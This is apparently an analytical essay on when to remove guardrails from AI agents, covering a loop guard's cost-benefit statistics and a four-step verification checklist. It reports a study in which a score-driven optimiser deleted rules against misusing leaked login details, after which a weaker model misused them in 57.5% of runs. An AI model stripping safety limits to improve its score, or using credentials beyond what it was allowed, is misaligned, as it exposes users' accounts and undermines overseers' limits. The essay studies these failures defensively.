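If the guard was working and logged every block, the upper limit on the share of sessions with a loop it detects is about 0.64%. Another 90 sessions without a logged block would lower that limit only to 0.54%. Even if the true rate were 0.64%, there would be a 56% chance of seeing no blocks in the next 90 sessions, so waiting for them should hardly affect the decision.

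The cost of a loop matters much more. If a loop costs $10,000, the guard saves an average of $64 per session at a rate of 0.64%, and $54 at 0.54%. These are the largest savings consistent with the record, not the most likely. Someone who initially considered every rate equally plausible would now estimate the chance of a loop in the next session at 1 in 472, which makes the guard worth about $21 for that session. The calculation excludes loops that the guard can't recognise, because it wouldn't have stopped them.

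The team has to compare that saving with what the guard costs. Gutierrez Public Lab counts 12 hooks that add a delay to every tool call but has not measured how long each takes. If the loop guard adds 50 milliseconds to each of 200 calls, it adds ten seconds per session, or about 17 cents at $60 an hour. If a loop costs $10,000, the guard pays for itself by stopping one loop in every 60,000 sessions, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 180,000 silent sessions. If a loop wastes only $5 of computing time, the guard saves at most 3 cents per session, which is less than the 17 cents it costs, so the existing record already supports removing it.

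False alarms also count against a guard. A guard that has never fired has had none so far, but a single false alarm that interrupts a legitimate long task could do more harm than the delay the guard adds over years. A newer model may also no longer make the mistake that the guard was installed to prevent, which is another reason to remove it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model each rule was for and, after an upgrade, replaying the original failure without the rule. When Giampieri moved one set of four instructions to a stronger model, his program marked two of them as removable.

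A guardrail can also be worth keeping in case the model changes. So and colleagues gave an agent notes containing other people's login details, along with four written rules against using them. With the model they mainly used, either of two rules was enough to prevent misuse, so deleting one of them had almost no visible effect. In one experiment, an automatic process that kept only changes that improved the agent's score deleted three of the four rules. Misuse by the original model rose only from zero to 2.5%, below the 5% that the researchers counted as harmful. A weaker model given the remaining instructions misused the login details in 57.5% of runs.

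Testing guardrails by removing them one at a time can therefore make each look unnecessary even when they are essential together. So and colleagues' safer procedure accepts a removal only if the system would still be safe after losing any one of the remaining rules. None of the six test loops that used this procedure ended up unprotected, compared with five of the six that judged removals by task success alone. Similarly, the loop guard may not trigger because a time limit or spending cap ends long runs first.

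*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) separates instructions about how to do a task from limits on what the agent is allowed to do. A more capable model may not need the instructions, but its success on permitted tasks is no evidence that the limits are unnecessary, because those tasks never tested them. A loop guard is closer to an instruction, and a rule against deleting customer data is a limit.

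A guard's silence is useful only if the guard was in a position to fire, so a team should make four checks before it compares costs:

1. **Is the guard active?** Look for evidence that it ran, without crashing, in recent sessions of every kind. If it wasn't running, the 470 sessions contain no information about how often it would have been useful.
2. **Does it block a planted case?** Give it a harmless loop, in more than one form. If it lets the loop through, the team has to repair it before it can decide whether to keep it.
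3. **Was there an opportunity?** Suppose only 47 of the 470 sessions ran long enough to get stuck in a loop. The upper limit for such sessions is then about 6%, and the guard could be worth more than $600 in each of them. A team that plans to leave its agents running overnight should use this figure, not $64.
4. **Would a failure have left a record?** Check that the guard logs its blocks, and look for loops it missed in something independent, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill shows runaway sessions, the guard is failing to recognise them.

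The checks that take the least effort come first, and if one fails, it is too early to run the later ones. A guard that passes all four but still causes more trouble than it could prevent is a fair candidate for removal. Reducing it to a warning would end the false blocks, but not the delay if it still runs on every call. Limiting it to long or unattended sessions would remove most of the delay and keep the protection where a loop could do the most damage.
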